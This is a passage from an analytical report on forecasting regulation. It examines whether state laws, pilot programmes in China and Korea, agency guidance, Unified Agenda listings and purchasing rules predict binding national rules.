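Years without action should also lower the chance that a policy will ever become national. If 28% to 50% of the probability in the marijuana forecast lay after 2026, a policy that started with a 48% chance of ever becoming national now has a 21% to 32% chance. The makeup of the list suggests a lower base rate, which would reduce that chance further.

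The curve also ignores the lower ceiling on laws that only one party favours.

### Momentum and relief

State laws can help cause a national law, for example when companies that already comply want their rivals to have to comply too. They can also make one less likely, because the people who most wanted the law may already have it in their own states and stop pushing.

Shipan and Volden (2006), in *Bottom-Up Federalism*, looked for both effects of city smoking laws on state ones between 1975 and 2000. They call the first a snowball effect and the second a pressure valve effect. They studied limits on smoking in government buildings and in restaurants, and bans on selling loose cigarettes. For each state and year, they calculated the share of residents already living under a city law of the same kind, then used event history analysis to test whether a higher share made a state law more likely.

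Overall, the share of a state's residents under a city law had no detectable effect on the odds of a state law. But the result changed when the researchers accounted for how professional each legislature was, measured by an index of features such as pay, staff and session length. In the least professional legislatures, each additional 1% of residents under a city law cut the odds of a state law by about 4%. The effect shrank as professionalism rose, and reversed in the most professional legislatures. On balance, city laws lowered the odds of a state law in just over half of the states, and clearly raised them in only a small group.

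In states where legislators received no salary, the yearly chance of a state restaurant law was 4% if no city had such a law and almost zero if city laws covered half the population. Where legislators earned $70,000, the same increase in coverage raised the chance from under 2% to over 16% a year, or from less than 10% to more than 58% over five years. The same city laws should therefore have raised a forecaster's estimate in a state with well-paid legislators and lowered it in a state with unpaid ones.

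The effect of city laws also depended on how influential health groups were. City laws raised the odds of a state law where health groups were among the state's ten most influential lobbies, and reduced them where health groups were outside the top 20. But when Shipan and Volden looked at each kind of law separately, this pattern was clear only for laws on loose cigarettes.

Congress has full-time members and large staffs, so by this reasoning state laws should build momentum there. But the relationship between cities and states is only a rough guide to the one between states and Congress. Shipan and Volden also suggest that momentum is more likely when one place's problem spills over into the next. That fits the methamphetamine laws, since a buyer could drive to a state where the ingredients were still easy to get. The spillover condition applies less where a state can protect its own residents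 from companies based elsewhere.

### Laws that Congress did not follow

Data-breach notification is a clear case of states acting and Congress not following. These laws require companies to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. California passed the first in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one. Congress has written breach rules for particular sectors, such as health care. It has not passed a general law, even though the number of states with one exceeded every threshold for national action in Connor and Clauset's data.

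A likely explanation is that once every state requires notice, people everywhere already get it, so the main benefit left for a national law is to spare companies from complying with fifty versions.

State coverage of consumer privacy is further from complete but growing fast. California passed the first broad consumer privacy law in 2018. The number of states with one rose from 20 to 24 during 2026, when Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont joined, according to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog. The total depends on which laws count as comprehensive, and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Vermont’s Stringent Privacy Law and Louisiana’s Fast Compliance Timeline Amplify Enforcement Risk* puts it at 23.

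The number of states rose from one in 2018 to 24 in 2026, which implies a growth rate of about 0.48 on the simplified curve. With a threshold of 25 states, the forecast year for a national law is 2026. Given that no national law has passed yet, the curve implies an even chance of one by 2028 and near certainty by 2034.

People who follow Congress see it differently. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quotes Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an organisation for privacy professionals, who said the chance of a comprehensive federal privacy law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small". Attempts in 2022 and 2024 had failed. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer, told Quinlan that some past bills failed because legislators from California and other states did not want to lose their own states' laws.

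The privacy laws also don't create much of a spillover problem for the states that pass them, because they all apply to out-of-state companies that do business in the state or collect data about its residents (Solove 2026, *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*). A Californian therefore has little to gain from a national law unless it is stronger than California's.

### When industry asks for one national rule

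A company that opposed a law in every state may still ask Congress for one, usually after some states have passed laws it can't avoid and it expects a national law to be milder than the strictest of them. Congress can write a national law as a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or as a ceiling, which forbids them to. A floor does little to simplify compliance, so companies that want a single rule instead of a patchwork of state laws ask Congress to preempt those laws with a ceiling.

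The number of state laws probably matters less here than how strict the strictest ones are. Solove finds that the privacy laws have more similarities than differences, so a company that already complies with several may find that the next one costs little to comply with. The costly laws are the outliers, such as Illinois's law on fingerprints and face scans, which individuals can sue to enforce. In StateScoop's *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026), Zweifel-Keegan describes companies asking why they should support a national standard that leaves the Illinois law in place. By that reasoning, Vermont's strict new law is a better sign of pressure for preemption than the other three that passed this year.

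The SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026, mostly follows the framework that most states with privacy laws already use, according to Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2026). It would stop states from enforcing privacy laws that "relate to" its provisions, and individuals could not sue under it. *US House Introduces New National Privacy Framework* explains that industry could also propose codes of conduct for the Secretary of Commerce to recognise, and a company that followed a recognised code would be presumed to comply unless someone showed otherwise.

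The wording of the preemption clause determines how much state law survives. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* asks Congress to avoid the narrower term "covering". Under that term, the national law would override a state law only if the two dealt with substantially the same subject, so a state could regulate something that Congress had left out. "Relate to" is broader, and opponents at the June hearing said that the bill would also override narrower laws such as Illinois's and Washington State's law on health data.

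A preemptive national law can be weaker than the states' laws because companies and their allies shape the model before Congress sees it. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that opposes the bill, testified that the common state model began as a draft that technology companies wrote in Washington State. It failed there, passed in Virginia and spread, and its backers then presented it to Congress as the consensus of the states. If Fitzgerald is right, the number of states that have adopted the model partly reflects the companies' lobbying, and a national law based on it would be a result of the same lobbying.

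Supporters of the bill reply that many people have no comprehensive privacy law, an argument subcommittee chair Gus Bilirakis made at the hearing, according to IAPP's *US SECURE Data Act faces criticism during first hearing in Congress*. Both sides could be right, since the same law could add duties for companies in about half the states and remove some in California. Scorers have to decide in advance how to count mixed cases like this one. Another is a House proposal, described by Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, that would override state laws on artificial intelligence for three years.

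Strict state laws give companies a reason to want a preemptive bill, but they also make one harder to pass, because residents of those states could lose protections and their representatives may object. California alone has 52 of the 435 seats in the House. At the June hearing, the subcommittee split along party lines over the SECURE Data Act. Unless one party gains three-fifths of the Senate, the bill will probably pass only if some Democrats accept the loss of stronger state laws or some Republicans accept a national law that lets states go further.

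## Do pilot programmes become permanent rules?

How well a pilot predicts a permanent rule depends on why the government is running it, and officials don't always say why.

### Four reasons to run a pilot

Some governments run a pilot because they don't know whether the rule works. A forecaster then has little reason to expect a permanent rule until the results come in. A pilot designed as a serious test usually has comparison sites, a plan for measuring results and a few sites where the rule is likely to be hard to apply.

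Other regulators have already chosen the rule and use the pilot to train inspectors or fix the paperwork. A published date for the national version is often a sign of this. Such a pilot is almost a formal step towards the rule, like an agency's published proposal, and should predict the rule nearly as well.

A pilot can also build public support for a rule. In 2006 Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city centre for seven months, although most residents had opposed the idea. Support grew during the trial, residents voted that September to keep the charge, and it became permanent in 2007. For a pilot like this, polls are probably a better predictor of whether the rule will become permanent than the official evaluation.

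Some pilots let a government put off a decision. It can tell supporters that work is under way and opponents that nothing is final. Such pilots make a rule less likely in the near term, and the usual sign is repeated extensions. But a slow pilot hasn't necessarily stalled. China began testing carbon trading in 2011 and did not expand it nationwide until 2021.

### How many of China's pilots went national

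China has tested policies this way for decades. A central ministry names a few provinces, cities or counties as "experimentation points", and the government extends the policy nationwide if it judges the trial a success. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, collected nearly every government document from 1980 to 2020 that mentioned experimentation points or experimental zones, 19,812 in total. They grouped the documents into 633 experiments under 98 central ministries and commissions, and matched each central document that launched an experiment to the local documents that carried it out. They counted an experiment as a success if a later central document extended it nationwide. The figures below come from this working paper, and Wang and Yang (2025) report the same three main findings in the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*.

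About 104 of the experiments were still running. Of the rest, 53.9% had become national policy, a share that barely changed over the four decades. Experiments took 2.25 years on average to either become national policy or stop spreading.

The 53.9% figure measures precision because the data include pilots that did not become permanent rules. It covers only pilots that a central ministry had formally backed, so it leaves out local trials that Beijing never noticed. The data also have no matching list of policies that China considered without a pilot, so they can't be used to estimate how much a pilot raises the odds of a permanent rule.

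As with Connor and Clauset's list of state policies, not every national policy here is binding regulation. One of the 633 experiments changed how counties and the governments above them handle public money, which puts no duty on people outside government. Another cut the paperwork for opening a firm. So the share of pilots that led to new duties for the public is below 53.9%, by an unknown amount.

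It is hard to tell when a pilot is failing, because the government usually stops adding sites rather than cancelling it. A pilot can also fail after expanding widely. The county finance experiment covered 1,246 counties over more than ten waves, then ended in 2015 without going national.

Experiments were more likely to go national when the central government had set out a detailed schedule for the national roll-out before the trial began. It had done so for 30.7% of the experiments, and 62.0% of those went national, compared with 36.2% of those with no schedule. Wang and Yang use the schedule to measure how certain the government was beforehand, so it roughly separates pilots for a rule already chosen from pilots meant for learning.

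The two shares average about 44%, not 53.9%, most likely because they count pilots still under way as not rolled out. If the unfinished pilots are spread evenly between the two groups, the corrected shares are about 76% and 44%. A schedule then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, which is useful but lower than the invented pilot's in the scoring example. About a quarter of the finished pilots with a schedule never went national.

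### Test sites that flatter the policy

The planning commission that guides these experiments wants balanced, representative sites. To check whether it gets them, Wang and Yang compared income per head in the test sites and in places outside the trial in the year before each experiment began. If ministries chose sites at random, the test sites would be richer about half the time. They were richer in 80.7% of the experiments, and the gap was statistically significant at the 10% level in about half of all experiments.

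Politics explains nearly half of this tilt. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment were 22.3% more likely to be promoted, and cities ran more experiments when their leaders had more to gain. When a former provincial official became a minister, the ministry assigned that province 28.8% more experiments. The central government also tended to avoid places with recent unrest.

Once a trial started, counties spent about 5% more on the policy area under test, but spending did not rise in the same way when the policy reached the rest of the country. A typical pilot ran in a richer place, with extra money and often an ambitious leader, so its results were better than the country as a whole could expect. Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local growth shrank by 74% outside the test sites.

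Beijing did not fully correct for this. Some test counties happened to receive a windfall from land sales because of their terrain and national interest rates. The windfall had nothing to do with whether the policy worked, but the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national if a county's land revenue doubled during the trial. The chance also rose by 7.1 points if a new leader took over whose career incentives were one standard deviation stronger than the old leader's.

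For a forecaster, an unrepresentative pilot is therefore a better sign of a national policy than a representative one. This link was strongest for experiments with no schedule, where the government was supposedly still deciding. But an unrepresentative pilot is a worse guide to how the policy will perform, which matters for forecasting whether it will last. Wang and Yang count a policy as a success once the government extends it, so their 53.9% would include policies it later dropped.

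### Local ideas that reach Beijing

Most Chinese policies start without a central government pilot. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) traced where policies come from, using 3.7 million policy documents and government work reports. They took policy names from the yearly reports of prefectures, the tier of government between province and county, using the section that lists what the government did the year before. They kept specific names, such as the "river chief scheme", and dropped slogans such as "promoting environmental protection". Then they searched all the documents for the earliest appearance of each name.

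The dataset covers 115,679 policies that prefectures carried out between 2004 and 2020, of which 82% began with a local government. Nearly a third of these local policies never spread to another place. The central government adopted 26%, on average 5.7 years after they began.

The 54% and 26% success rates that separate studies report for Chinese trials measure different things. The 54% is the share of finished pilots that went national, among those a ministry had already chosen to run. The 26% is the share of all local government initiatives that Beijing either made national or put into a central pilot.

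Beijing therefore takes up about 26 of every 100 local ideas. If it piloted all 26 and the usual 54% succeeded, 14 would become national policy. If it adopted them all nationally without pilots, the figure would be 26. The range is rough, partly because the studies divide policies differently. Wang and Yang merged related trials into 633 broad experiments over four decades, while Luo and colleagues counted every named policy, so their 26% is based on 24,322 local ideas. Still, a forecaster who sees a Chinese city try something new should start with a roughly 14% to 26% chance that it will become national policy, and move towards 54% only when a ministry launches its own pilot.

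Neither starting point forecasts a statute, because Luo and colleagues deliberately left statutes out. The documents they studied bind lower levels of government through the chain of command. Some also bind firms, but many only offer money to an industry.

The value of local trials as a sign of later regulation may also have changed after 2013, soon after Xi Jinping took power. Before then, prefecture leaders who pioneered policies that spread were more likely to win promotion. That advantage disappeared within three years, and leaders who were quick to adopt central policies did better. The number of prefectures that the average central policy reached within three years nearly tripled from about ten, while local policies still reached about five. Central policies rose from about 30% to 42% of a typical prefecture's programme.

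A company in a Chinese city should therefore pay more attention to central documents than it did in 2010, because its own city is now much more likely to act on them. It is less clear whether Beijing now takes up fewer local ideas. The 26% covers the whole period, and ideas from its last few years had not had the usual 5.7 years to reach the centre. But the number of new experiments ministries launched each year peaked at 76 in 2013 and had nearly halved by 2020.

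Another sign is whether the official behind the idea stays in office. When a prefecture's leader left, the spread of policies that had begun there slowed by about 42% and did not recover, probably because nobody else would get the credit for them.

### Sandboxes and the rules they suspend

In a regulatory sandbox, a rule usually matters only if it stands in the way of a firm's product. Many countries copied the model of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which opened its sandbox in 2016. A firm typically gets a restricted licence, tries its product on a limited number of customers, and then asks the FCA to lift the restrictions. The FCA can waive some of its own rules for a test, but not an Act of Parliament. A test can succeed without any rule changing, since the firm ends up with an ordinary licence under the existing rules. The share of sandbox firms that go on to get a licence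 or raise money therefore measures how the firms did, not how often sandboxes lead to new rules.

South Korea is a better test case because its sandboxes suspend rules that would otherwise prohibit the business. Since 2019, firms there have been able to apply for a temporary exemption, which normally lasts two years and can be extended for two more. If the law has not changed by the time the exemption ends, the prohibition applies to the firm again.

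The South Korean government counts the rule changes that result from its regulatory sandbox. Lee's *Acceleration of 'Regulatory Sandbox' Legal Revisions... 9 Completed, 64 in Preparation* reports that the first 227 approvals had led to 9 completed changes by April 2020. Smart City Korea's *What has changed in our daily life in the regulatory sandbox* reports that after three years, 129 of more than 600 exemptions had led to a change. Kim and Cho's *Socio-Technical Transitions* (2025) cites 1,737 approvals and 372 rule changes by January 2025. The ratio of rule changes to approvals rose from 4% to about 21%, then stayed there even as the number of approvals nearly tripled.

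The share is much higher in Kim and Cho's own dataset, which runs to August 2025. The related legal or administrative changes had been completed for 1,374 of its 2,136 approved projects, or 64%. Seven more months can't account for the difference. The lower figure is probably a count of rule changes and the higher one a count of projects. One amendment can free every firm with the same business, and Korean ministries often approve several such firms. If 372 changes covered most of the 1,374 projects, each change covered between three and four on average.

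Both figures could be right, but they are useful to different people. The 64% is closer to what a firm with an exemption needs, because the firm wants to know whether the rule blocking it will change. Ten approvals of similar storage businesses raise only one policy question, so someone forecasting regulation needs the share of distinct rules that changed. Neither figure gives that, because the number of distinct rules that blocked the 2,136 projects is missing.

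Most of the changes are permissions. Korean law tends to prohibit whatever it doesn't expressly allow, so a change usually creates a new category of lawful business, perhaps with licence conditions. A change that only removes a prohibition doesn't count as binding regulation under the strict definition.

Kim and Cho also found that more news coverage of a technology went with faster reform and more consumer searches went with slower reform, while patent applications made no clear difference. The news result is hard to use for forecasting because their monthly data run until two years after each approval, so some of the articles may have been about the reform itself. They also grouped changes that took more than three years with changes that never came.

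Korea has been slow to replace some pilots with permanent rules. Yun (2026) notes in *Care Robots* that the government can grant an exemption without having to revise the law before the exemption expires. Home-sharing, a business more than ten years old, was still operating under exemptions in 2026. Lucent Block, a platform that sells small shares in buildings, entered the financial sandbox in 2021 and needed an extension because the permanent rules were late.

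Permanent rules don't necessarily help the firm that took part in the trial, either. 유 (2026), in *4년 실증 끝 '퇴출'… 제도화 문턱서 무너진 혁신 스타트업*, describes a Korean start-up that was out of the market after four years of testing, just as its field was about to get a permanent regulatory system. The pilot was a success for forecasting regulation but a failure for the start-up's investors.

In August 2026 Korea's prime minister announced plans to make revision of the law mandatory, according to Yun. If that happens, a new exemption will be a much stronger sign of a rule change than the record since 2019 suggests. The requirement may also make ministries more reluctant to grant exemptions. Applications to the technology sandbox had already fallen from 110 in 2024 to 67 in 2025.

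Elsewhere there can be too few pilots to estimate how often they become permanent. METI's *規制のサンドボックス制度、グレーゾーン解消制度及び新事業特例制度の活用結果* (2026), a report from Japan's economy ministry, lists 21 sandbox approvals under that ministry since the scheme began, and none in the year to March 2026. The European Union's pilot regime for tokenised securities, which are shares and bonds recorded on a blockchain or similar ledger, is a single scheme. It has applied since March 2023 and exempts approved trading and settlement firms from parts of the ordinary rules. The regulation requires the Commission to report on whether to extend the regime, amend it, make it permanent or end it. This requirement helps a forecaster predict when a decision will come, but not what it will be.

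### Laws with an expiry date

Legislatures sometimes pass laws for a fixed number of years. These laws already bind people, so forecasters have to predict whether they will continue after that period.

A law with an expiry date is easier to end than an ordinary law, because its opponents only have to block its renewal, not assemble a majority to repeal it. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and in 2004 it let the ban lapse. A forecaster who judged the ban's chances by how rarely Congress repeals laws would have been far too confident that it would survive.

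Temporary laws can also last for decades. The US tax credit for company research began in 1981 as a temporary measure, and Congress extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Firms that claimed the credit had a financial reason to lobby for each renewal.

These two cases don't show how often pilots become permanent, and anyone calculating that rate would have to decide how to count renewals. With a five-year window, the research credit would count as failing to become permanent six times in a row, although companies could claim it for nearly all of those years.

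## Does agency guidance come before binding rules?

Agencies publish far more guidance than rules, so most guidance can't be a first step towards a rule. *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking*, from Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that wants tighter limits on guidance, reports almost 110,000 federal guidance documents in 2022. Raso's *Strategic or Sincere?* (2010) cites 3,718 rules for 2006. At that pace agencies would issue about 37,000 rules in ten years. Even if each rule had grown out of a different guidance document, only about a third of the documents would have led to one. The true share is probably far lower, because many rules are routine orders, such as those telling airlines to fix a fault in one type of aircraft.

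### Why agencies issue guidance

Some agencies issue guidance because they need to act quickly. After the attacks of September 2001, the new Department of Homeland Security had to change airline security faster than notice and comment would allow. By August 2008 it had 67 significant guidance documents in force and had issued 170 significant rules, the highest ratio of guidance to rules among the 15 departments and agencies that Raso compared. An agency in this position may write a rule once it has more time.

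Other agencies issue guidance because they are unsure what to require, as with the early guidance on drones, cryptocurrency and AI. Aviation regulators often revise technical advice as new studies and inspection reports come in, and a rule would take much longer to correct. In these cases, guidance may lead to a rule once the facts are clearer, or the agency may just keep revising the guidance.

An agency may also lack the legal power to demand what it wants. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) once promised fewer inspections to employers who met conditions that it could not have imposed directly. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the offer left employers with no real choice, so OSHA should have used notice and comment. Guidance of this kind is a weak predictor of a rule from the same agency, though it may show what the agency would like Congress to authorise.

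Critics worry most that agencies issue guidance to avoid scrutiny, because it attracts less attention from Congress than a proposed rule does and is harder to challenge in court. But the next agency head can easily cancel guidance. Political appointees stay only 18 to 24 months on average, so one who wants a policy to last has a reason to write a rule.

Raso counted the guidance documents and rules that five agencies issued from 1996 to 2006 to test whether agency heads use guidance to avoid rulemaking. If they did, they should have relied more on guidance as a president's time ran out, but the ratio peaked at 11.4 guidance documents per rule in a president's third year and fell to 2.3 in the eighth. The ratio was higher when the president's party did not control Congress (9.4 against 7.0), but the difference was well within the margin of error. Agencies that faced more congressional hearings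 issued relatively less guidance. Raso concludes that avoidance is uncommon, but the sample covers only five agencies and eleven years, and only one president in it reached an eighth year.

Raso also found 723 significant guidance documents in force in 2008, compared with 9,338 significant rules that the same departments had issued since 1993. That count leaves out the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which relies heavily on guidance, and every independent agency. The departments also decided which of their documents were significant, subject to White House review.

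### Draft, substitute or passing position

Guidance can come before a binding rule and later substitute for one on the same subject. In 1990 OSHA published guidelines for meatpacking plants on preventing injuries from repetitive work. Ten years later it issued a binding rule that covered such injuries across most of the economy. Congress cancelled the rule in March 2001 under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn a recent rule by simple majorities if the president agrees. The Act also bars the agency from issuing a similar rule without new legislation. OSHA went back to voluntary guidelines, this time for nursing homes, grocery shops and poultry plants.

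A rule can also reverse the guidance that came before it. In a 2011 letter, the Department of Education told colleges they should uphold a complaint of sexual harassment if it was more likely than not to be true. The Trump administration withdrew the letter in 2017, and its binding rule of 2020 let colleges require stronger proof. A forecaster who took the letter as a sign of binding rules would have been right, but a college that prepared for a stricter version of the letter would have prepared for the wrong rule.

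The next administration often withdraws guidance without replacing it. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lending, withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice.

Such reversals seem to be rare, judging by Raso's figures. Of the 723 documents in force in 2008, agencies had revised 103, or 14%, under George W. Bush (Raso reports 11.8%, which doesn't match these counts). The Department of Transportation accounted for 69 of the 103, mostly for technical reasons. Outside that department, the share revised was under 6%.

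But a list of documents in force in 2008 leaves out any that Bush's agencies had already withdrawn. It also includes guidance those agencies had written themselves and had little reason to change, such as guidance on the No Child Left Behind Act of 2002. The low figure therefore means that few of the surviving documents had been revised, but it doesn't measure how much guidance survives a change of president.

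### Guidance that firms already obey

If firms obey guidance as though it were binding, the agency has less need for a rule. The Regulatory Review's *Understanding and Addressing Controversies About Agency Guidance* (2018) traces the complaint that guidance works this way to Robert Anthony, a legal scholar who argued 25 years earlier that agencies often meant their guidance to bind. Parrillo (2018), a Yale law professor, told Congress about a newer study he did for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures.

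Parrillo interviewed 135 people in government, industry and advocacy groups. He found that firms often felt strong pressure to follow guidance, mostly because of how the law works rather than bad faith among officials. A company that needs an agency's approval before it can sell a product, or that deals with the same inspectors every year, has little to gain from arguing with the agency. Officials tend to stick to guidance because firms complain when an agency treats similar cases differently.

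A costly demand in guidance is probably a better sign of a later rule when the agency can only inspect and fine companies than when they need its approval. Makers of medical devices need the FDA's approval, so the agency can expect them to follow its guidance. The Environmental Protection Agency has less leverage to make a power plant operator install expensive equipment. Raso points out that the operator gains from going to court even if it loses, because the case delays the expense.

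Neither Raso nor Parrillo tracked individual guidance documents to see which became rules, so this is a hypothesis. The only figure for guidance's precision as a predictor is a rough upper limit of one third.

### Rules that agencies have announced

Formal announcements, starting with an entry in the Unified Agenda, are a stronger sign than guidance because the agency has said that it intends to write a rule. Nou and Stiglitz (2016), in *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure*, compared the Agenda with 65,833 proposals that agencies published in the *Federal Register* between 1983 and 2014, and estimated that agencies had listed only about 28% of them beforehand.

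Even 28% is generous. The Agenda contained 26,806 entries that agencies had labelled as proposed rules, and Nou and Stiglitz could not find a published proposal for 6,958 of them. Either the agency never proposed the rule or the matching software missed it. Nou and Stiglitz counted all 6,958 as rules that agencies had listed early and then proposed. Only 11,345 entries definitely came before a published proposal. The two extreme assumptions give these results:

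| Assumption about the 6,958 unmatched entries | Proposals that agencies had listed in advance | Advance entries that led to a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies proposed all of them | 28% | 100% |
| Agencies proposed none of them | 17% | 62% |

Agenda entries therefore have a low hit rate and moderate to high precision. If an agency finishes 70% to 88% of its proposals, as Liu's lowest estimate and the Interior Department's record suggest, an entry has a 43% to 88% chance of ending in a final rule.

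Important rules were much more likely to be on the Agenda beforehand. It listed about 70% of significant proposals and about 75% of those with effects of $100 million or more a year. Many of the missing proposals were minor. About 14% of all the proposals were orders to fix a fault in an aircraft or its parts. Agencies also differ, with the Federal Communications Commission listing under 10% of its proposals in advance and the Department of Housing and Urban Development listing over 70%.

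An agency can issue an advance notice years before a rule. It submits a draft to the White House much later. The office that reviews the draft normally has up to 90 days, so a submission usually means that publication is a few months away. But the White House can send a draft back or press the agency to withdraw it, and Nou and Stiglitz note that agencies do not publish every proposal that goes through review.

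The longer a proposed rule stays open, the less likely it is to become final. In the Interior Department's record, a proposal has about an 88% chance of becoming final when it is published, about 72% if it is still open after a year, and a little over 40% if it is still open after two. The exact figures may not hold for other departments.

### What agencies leave off the list

Agencies have reasons to keep a planned rule off the Agenda, and no court will strike down a rule because the agency failed to list it. Early notice gives opponents time to lobby while the agency can still easily change its mind. After a proposal appears, the courts require the final rule to be a foreseeable development of it, so the agency can say that it is no longer free to make the changes opponents want.

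Listing a rule can also win support. In 2015 the Justice Department listed a plan to bar more people from owning guns. Gun control groups welcomed it, and the National Rifle Association attacked it. An agency may therefore list a rule to please supporters, even if it is less committed to the rule than the listing suggests.

Nou and Stiglitz reasoned that if agencies hide rules strategically, they should list fewer when the president's opponents control at least one chamber of Congress. Listing fell by about 4 percentage points in those periods. Among proposals of more than 5,000 words, a group that excludes nearly all the aircraft orders, listing fell by about 7 points. The effect was clear for agencies under the president's direct control but not for independent ones.

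The 1994 midterm elections provide a sharper test. Republicans unexpectedly won the House on 8 November, and the autumn Agenda came out late, on 14 November, so agencies had a chance to react. Before the election, agencies had listed about 30% of their proposals in advance, and the share fell by about 7 percentage points immediately afterwards. This is a single episode, and other things may have changed at the same time, but it fits the longer record.

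A rule's absence from the Agenda is therefore weak evidence that it isn't coming. The Department of Agriculture proposed new country-of-origin labeling requirements for meat in March 2013 and made them final in May, before the spring edition of the Agenda came out in July. The requirements affected more than 7,000 firms.

### Has rulemaking slowed?

In the early 1990s several legal scholars argued that rulemaking had "ossified" because courts, Congress and the White House had added so many requirements that agencies took years over each rule or gave up on rules altogether. Some people suspected that agencies were turning to guidance to avoid these requirements, according to a review of Raso's study for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss one another's work.

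Yackee and Yackee tested the claim on their Interior Department data and found mixed and fairly weak evidence for it. The department kept issuing many rules and finished most of them quickly.

They measure from the date the agency publishes a proposal, though, and much of the delay may come earlier. Nou and Stiglitz cite a study of 42 rules whose proposals took agencies more than four years on average to develop. The Interior data also end in 1990, before Congress added several more requirements in 1995 and 1996. Both sides could be right if agencies handle routine rules quickly and spend years preparing difficult ones. For forecasters, that means the stage after a proposal is short and fairly predictable, but the long wait before it is hard to see from outside.

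Nou and Stiglitz also found that as proposals grew longer between 1983 and 2010, final rules mentioned fewer revisions. They take this as a sign that agencies now publish proposals in nearly final form. But Leahey found that most proposed obligations do not survive in recognisable wording, which suggests the opposite. Leahey's finding probably deserves more weight, because Nou and Stiglitz only counted uses of the words "revised" and "amended".

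### Forecasts for state agencies

State agencies also propose rules before adopting them, and companies sell forecasts of which will be adopted. LexisNexis, a legal data company, models more than 8,900 agencies using over 40 years of records. Its forecasts use the agency's past adoption rate, how many proposals it is handling now, how long the rule has been pending and what stage it has reached. The company says its forecasts are accurate more than 85% of the time.

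That figure means little without the adoption rate. If state agencies adopt 88% of their proposals, as the Interior Department did, someone who always guessed "adopted" would be right more often than a model with 85% accuracy. If they adopt only 60%, 85% accuracy is impressive. LexisNexis does not give the overall adoption rate alongside its accuracy claim. A buyer should ask for it, and for the share of failed proposals that the model predicted would fail.

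LexisNexis' *Predictive Patterns in the Regulatory Process* (2025) reports that each agency's adoption rate is very stable over time. If so, an agency's past rate is a good estimate of its future rate, and the open question is how much the rest of the model adds.

### The change of administration in 2025

An announced rule may never be issued if the president changes. On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop proposing or issuing rules until his appointees had reviewed them, as new presidents usually do. He also told them to withdraw rules that were waiting for publication.

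The FDA's plan to ban menthol cigarettes had passed nearly every stage when the agency withdrew it the day after the January 2025 inauguration. The agency had published an advance notice in 2013 and a proposal in 2022, and had sent the final rule to the White House in October 2023. In June 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, withdrew 14 proposals from 2022 and 2023 and said it would issue a new proposal if it returned to any of them.

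Congress could also cancel rules that were already final. Before 2017, it had used the Congressional Review Act to cancel only one, OSHA's repetitive-injury rule. In the first half of 2025, it used the Act to cancel 16 measures.

Some proposals survived, at least for a while. In August 2024, OSHA proposed a rule to protect workers from heat, and it went ahead with public hearings in the summer of 2025.

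The share of pending rules that survive a change of administration is uncertain, because agencies announce withdrawals but can leave proposals that nobody is working on open for years. A proper test would list every proposal open on inauguration day and record what had happened to each after a fixed period. It would also separate rules the new administration finished as planned from those it rewrote to reduce duties. Many of the major rules on the 2026 Agenda are deregulatory, so counting finished rules alone would overstate how many earlier plans survived.

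The election calendar matters more for slow rules. If the Interior Department's timing holds, about 43% of proposals are still open a year after publication. The fate of a proposal published in the last year of a presidency may therefore depend as much on the election as on its merits.

### Could governments make regulation easier to predict?

Masur and Nash argue that better predictions would benefit the public as well as firms, but firms have too little reason to produce them. The relevant information is scattered among officials, lobbyists and companies, and a firm that finds some of it cannot charge everyone else who benefits.

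Masur and Nash doubt that having the government reveal more about its plans would solve the problem. If a law required an agency to publish recordings of its meetings, officials would probably move the important conversations elsewhere. The Unified Agenda supports that doubt, since agencies already omit many rules they are supposed to list there. Masur and Nash also reject property rights in predictions, because the owner could rarely prove that another firm had used the prediction.

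They lean weakly towards requiring companies to publish their own predictions. The SEC came close to this in its 2010 guidance on climate disclosure. It told public companies to consider whether pending climate laws were reasonably likely to pass, and to assume they would unless management concluded otherwise. If a law would materially affect the business, the company had to tell investors.

The guidance had little effect on what companies disclosed. Masur and Nash show how guidance meant to reveal a bill's chance of passing could even reduce it, by encouraging companies to lobby. Suppose that disclosure would cost a company $500,000, and that showing the bill was unlikely to pass, which would excuse the company from disclosing, would cost $100,000. If the bill is likely to pass, the company can't honestly make that case. But if $300,000 of lobbying would make the bill unlikely to pass, the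 company could lobby, write the analysis and still save $100,000.

Masur and Nash suggest that regulators could instead require companies to state a probability for every relevant law or rule they think has, say, at least a 10% chance of being adopted, and to publish their evidence. Companies could then no longer simply assume that a bill will pass, but they would have less reason to gather evidence if they had to share it with competitors.

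The SEC adopted a binding climate rule in March 2024, 14 years after it issued climate guidance. It suspended the rule a month later, while companies and states challenged it in court, and stopped defending it in March 2025.

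## Do government purchasing rules spread to everyone else?

Unlike guidance, a purchasing rule is enforceable from the start, but only against companies that choose to sell to the government. A president can impose one by executive order, an agency can write one into its contracts, and Congress can add one to a spending or defence bill. None of these routes requires a law that covers the whole market.

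Suppliers bear the cost of complying with purchasing rules, though they may recover some of it through higher prices. Officials learn which requirements are unclear or too expensive, and businesses start offering testing and certification for the standard. All of this makes a general law easier to write. As with guidance, suppliers who already comply may want their rivals to face the same costs. That motive is weak for a company that sells only to the government, since its rivals for those contracts already face them.

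A purchasing rule can also weaken the case for a general law. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, point out that private buyers may lose interest in a cause if they think the public sector is already doing enough. Legislators might react the same way.

### From a purchasing ban to a market ban

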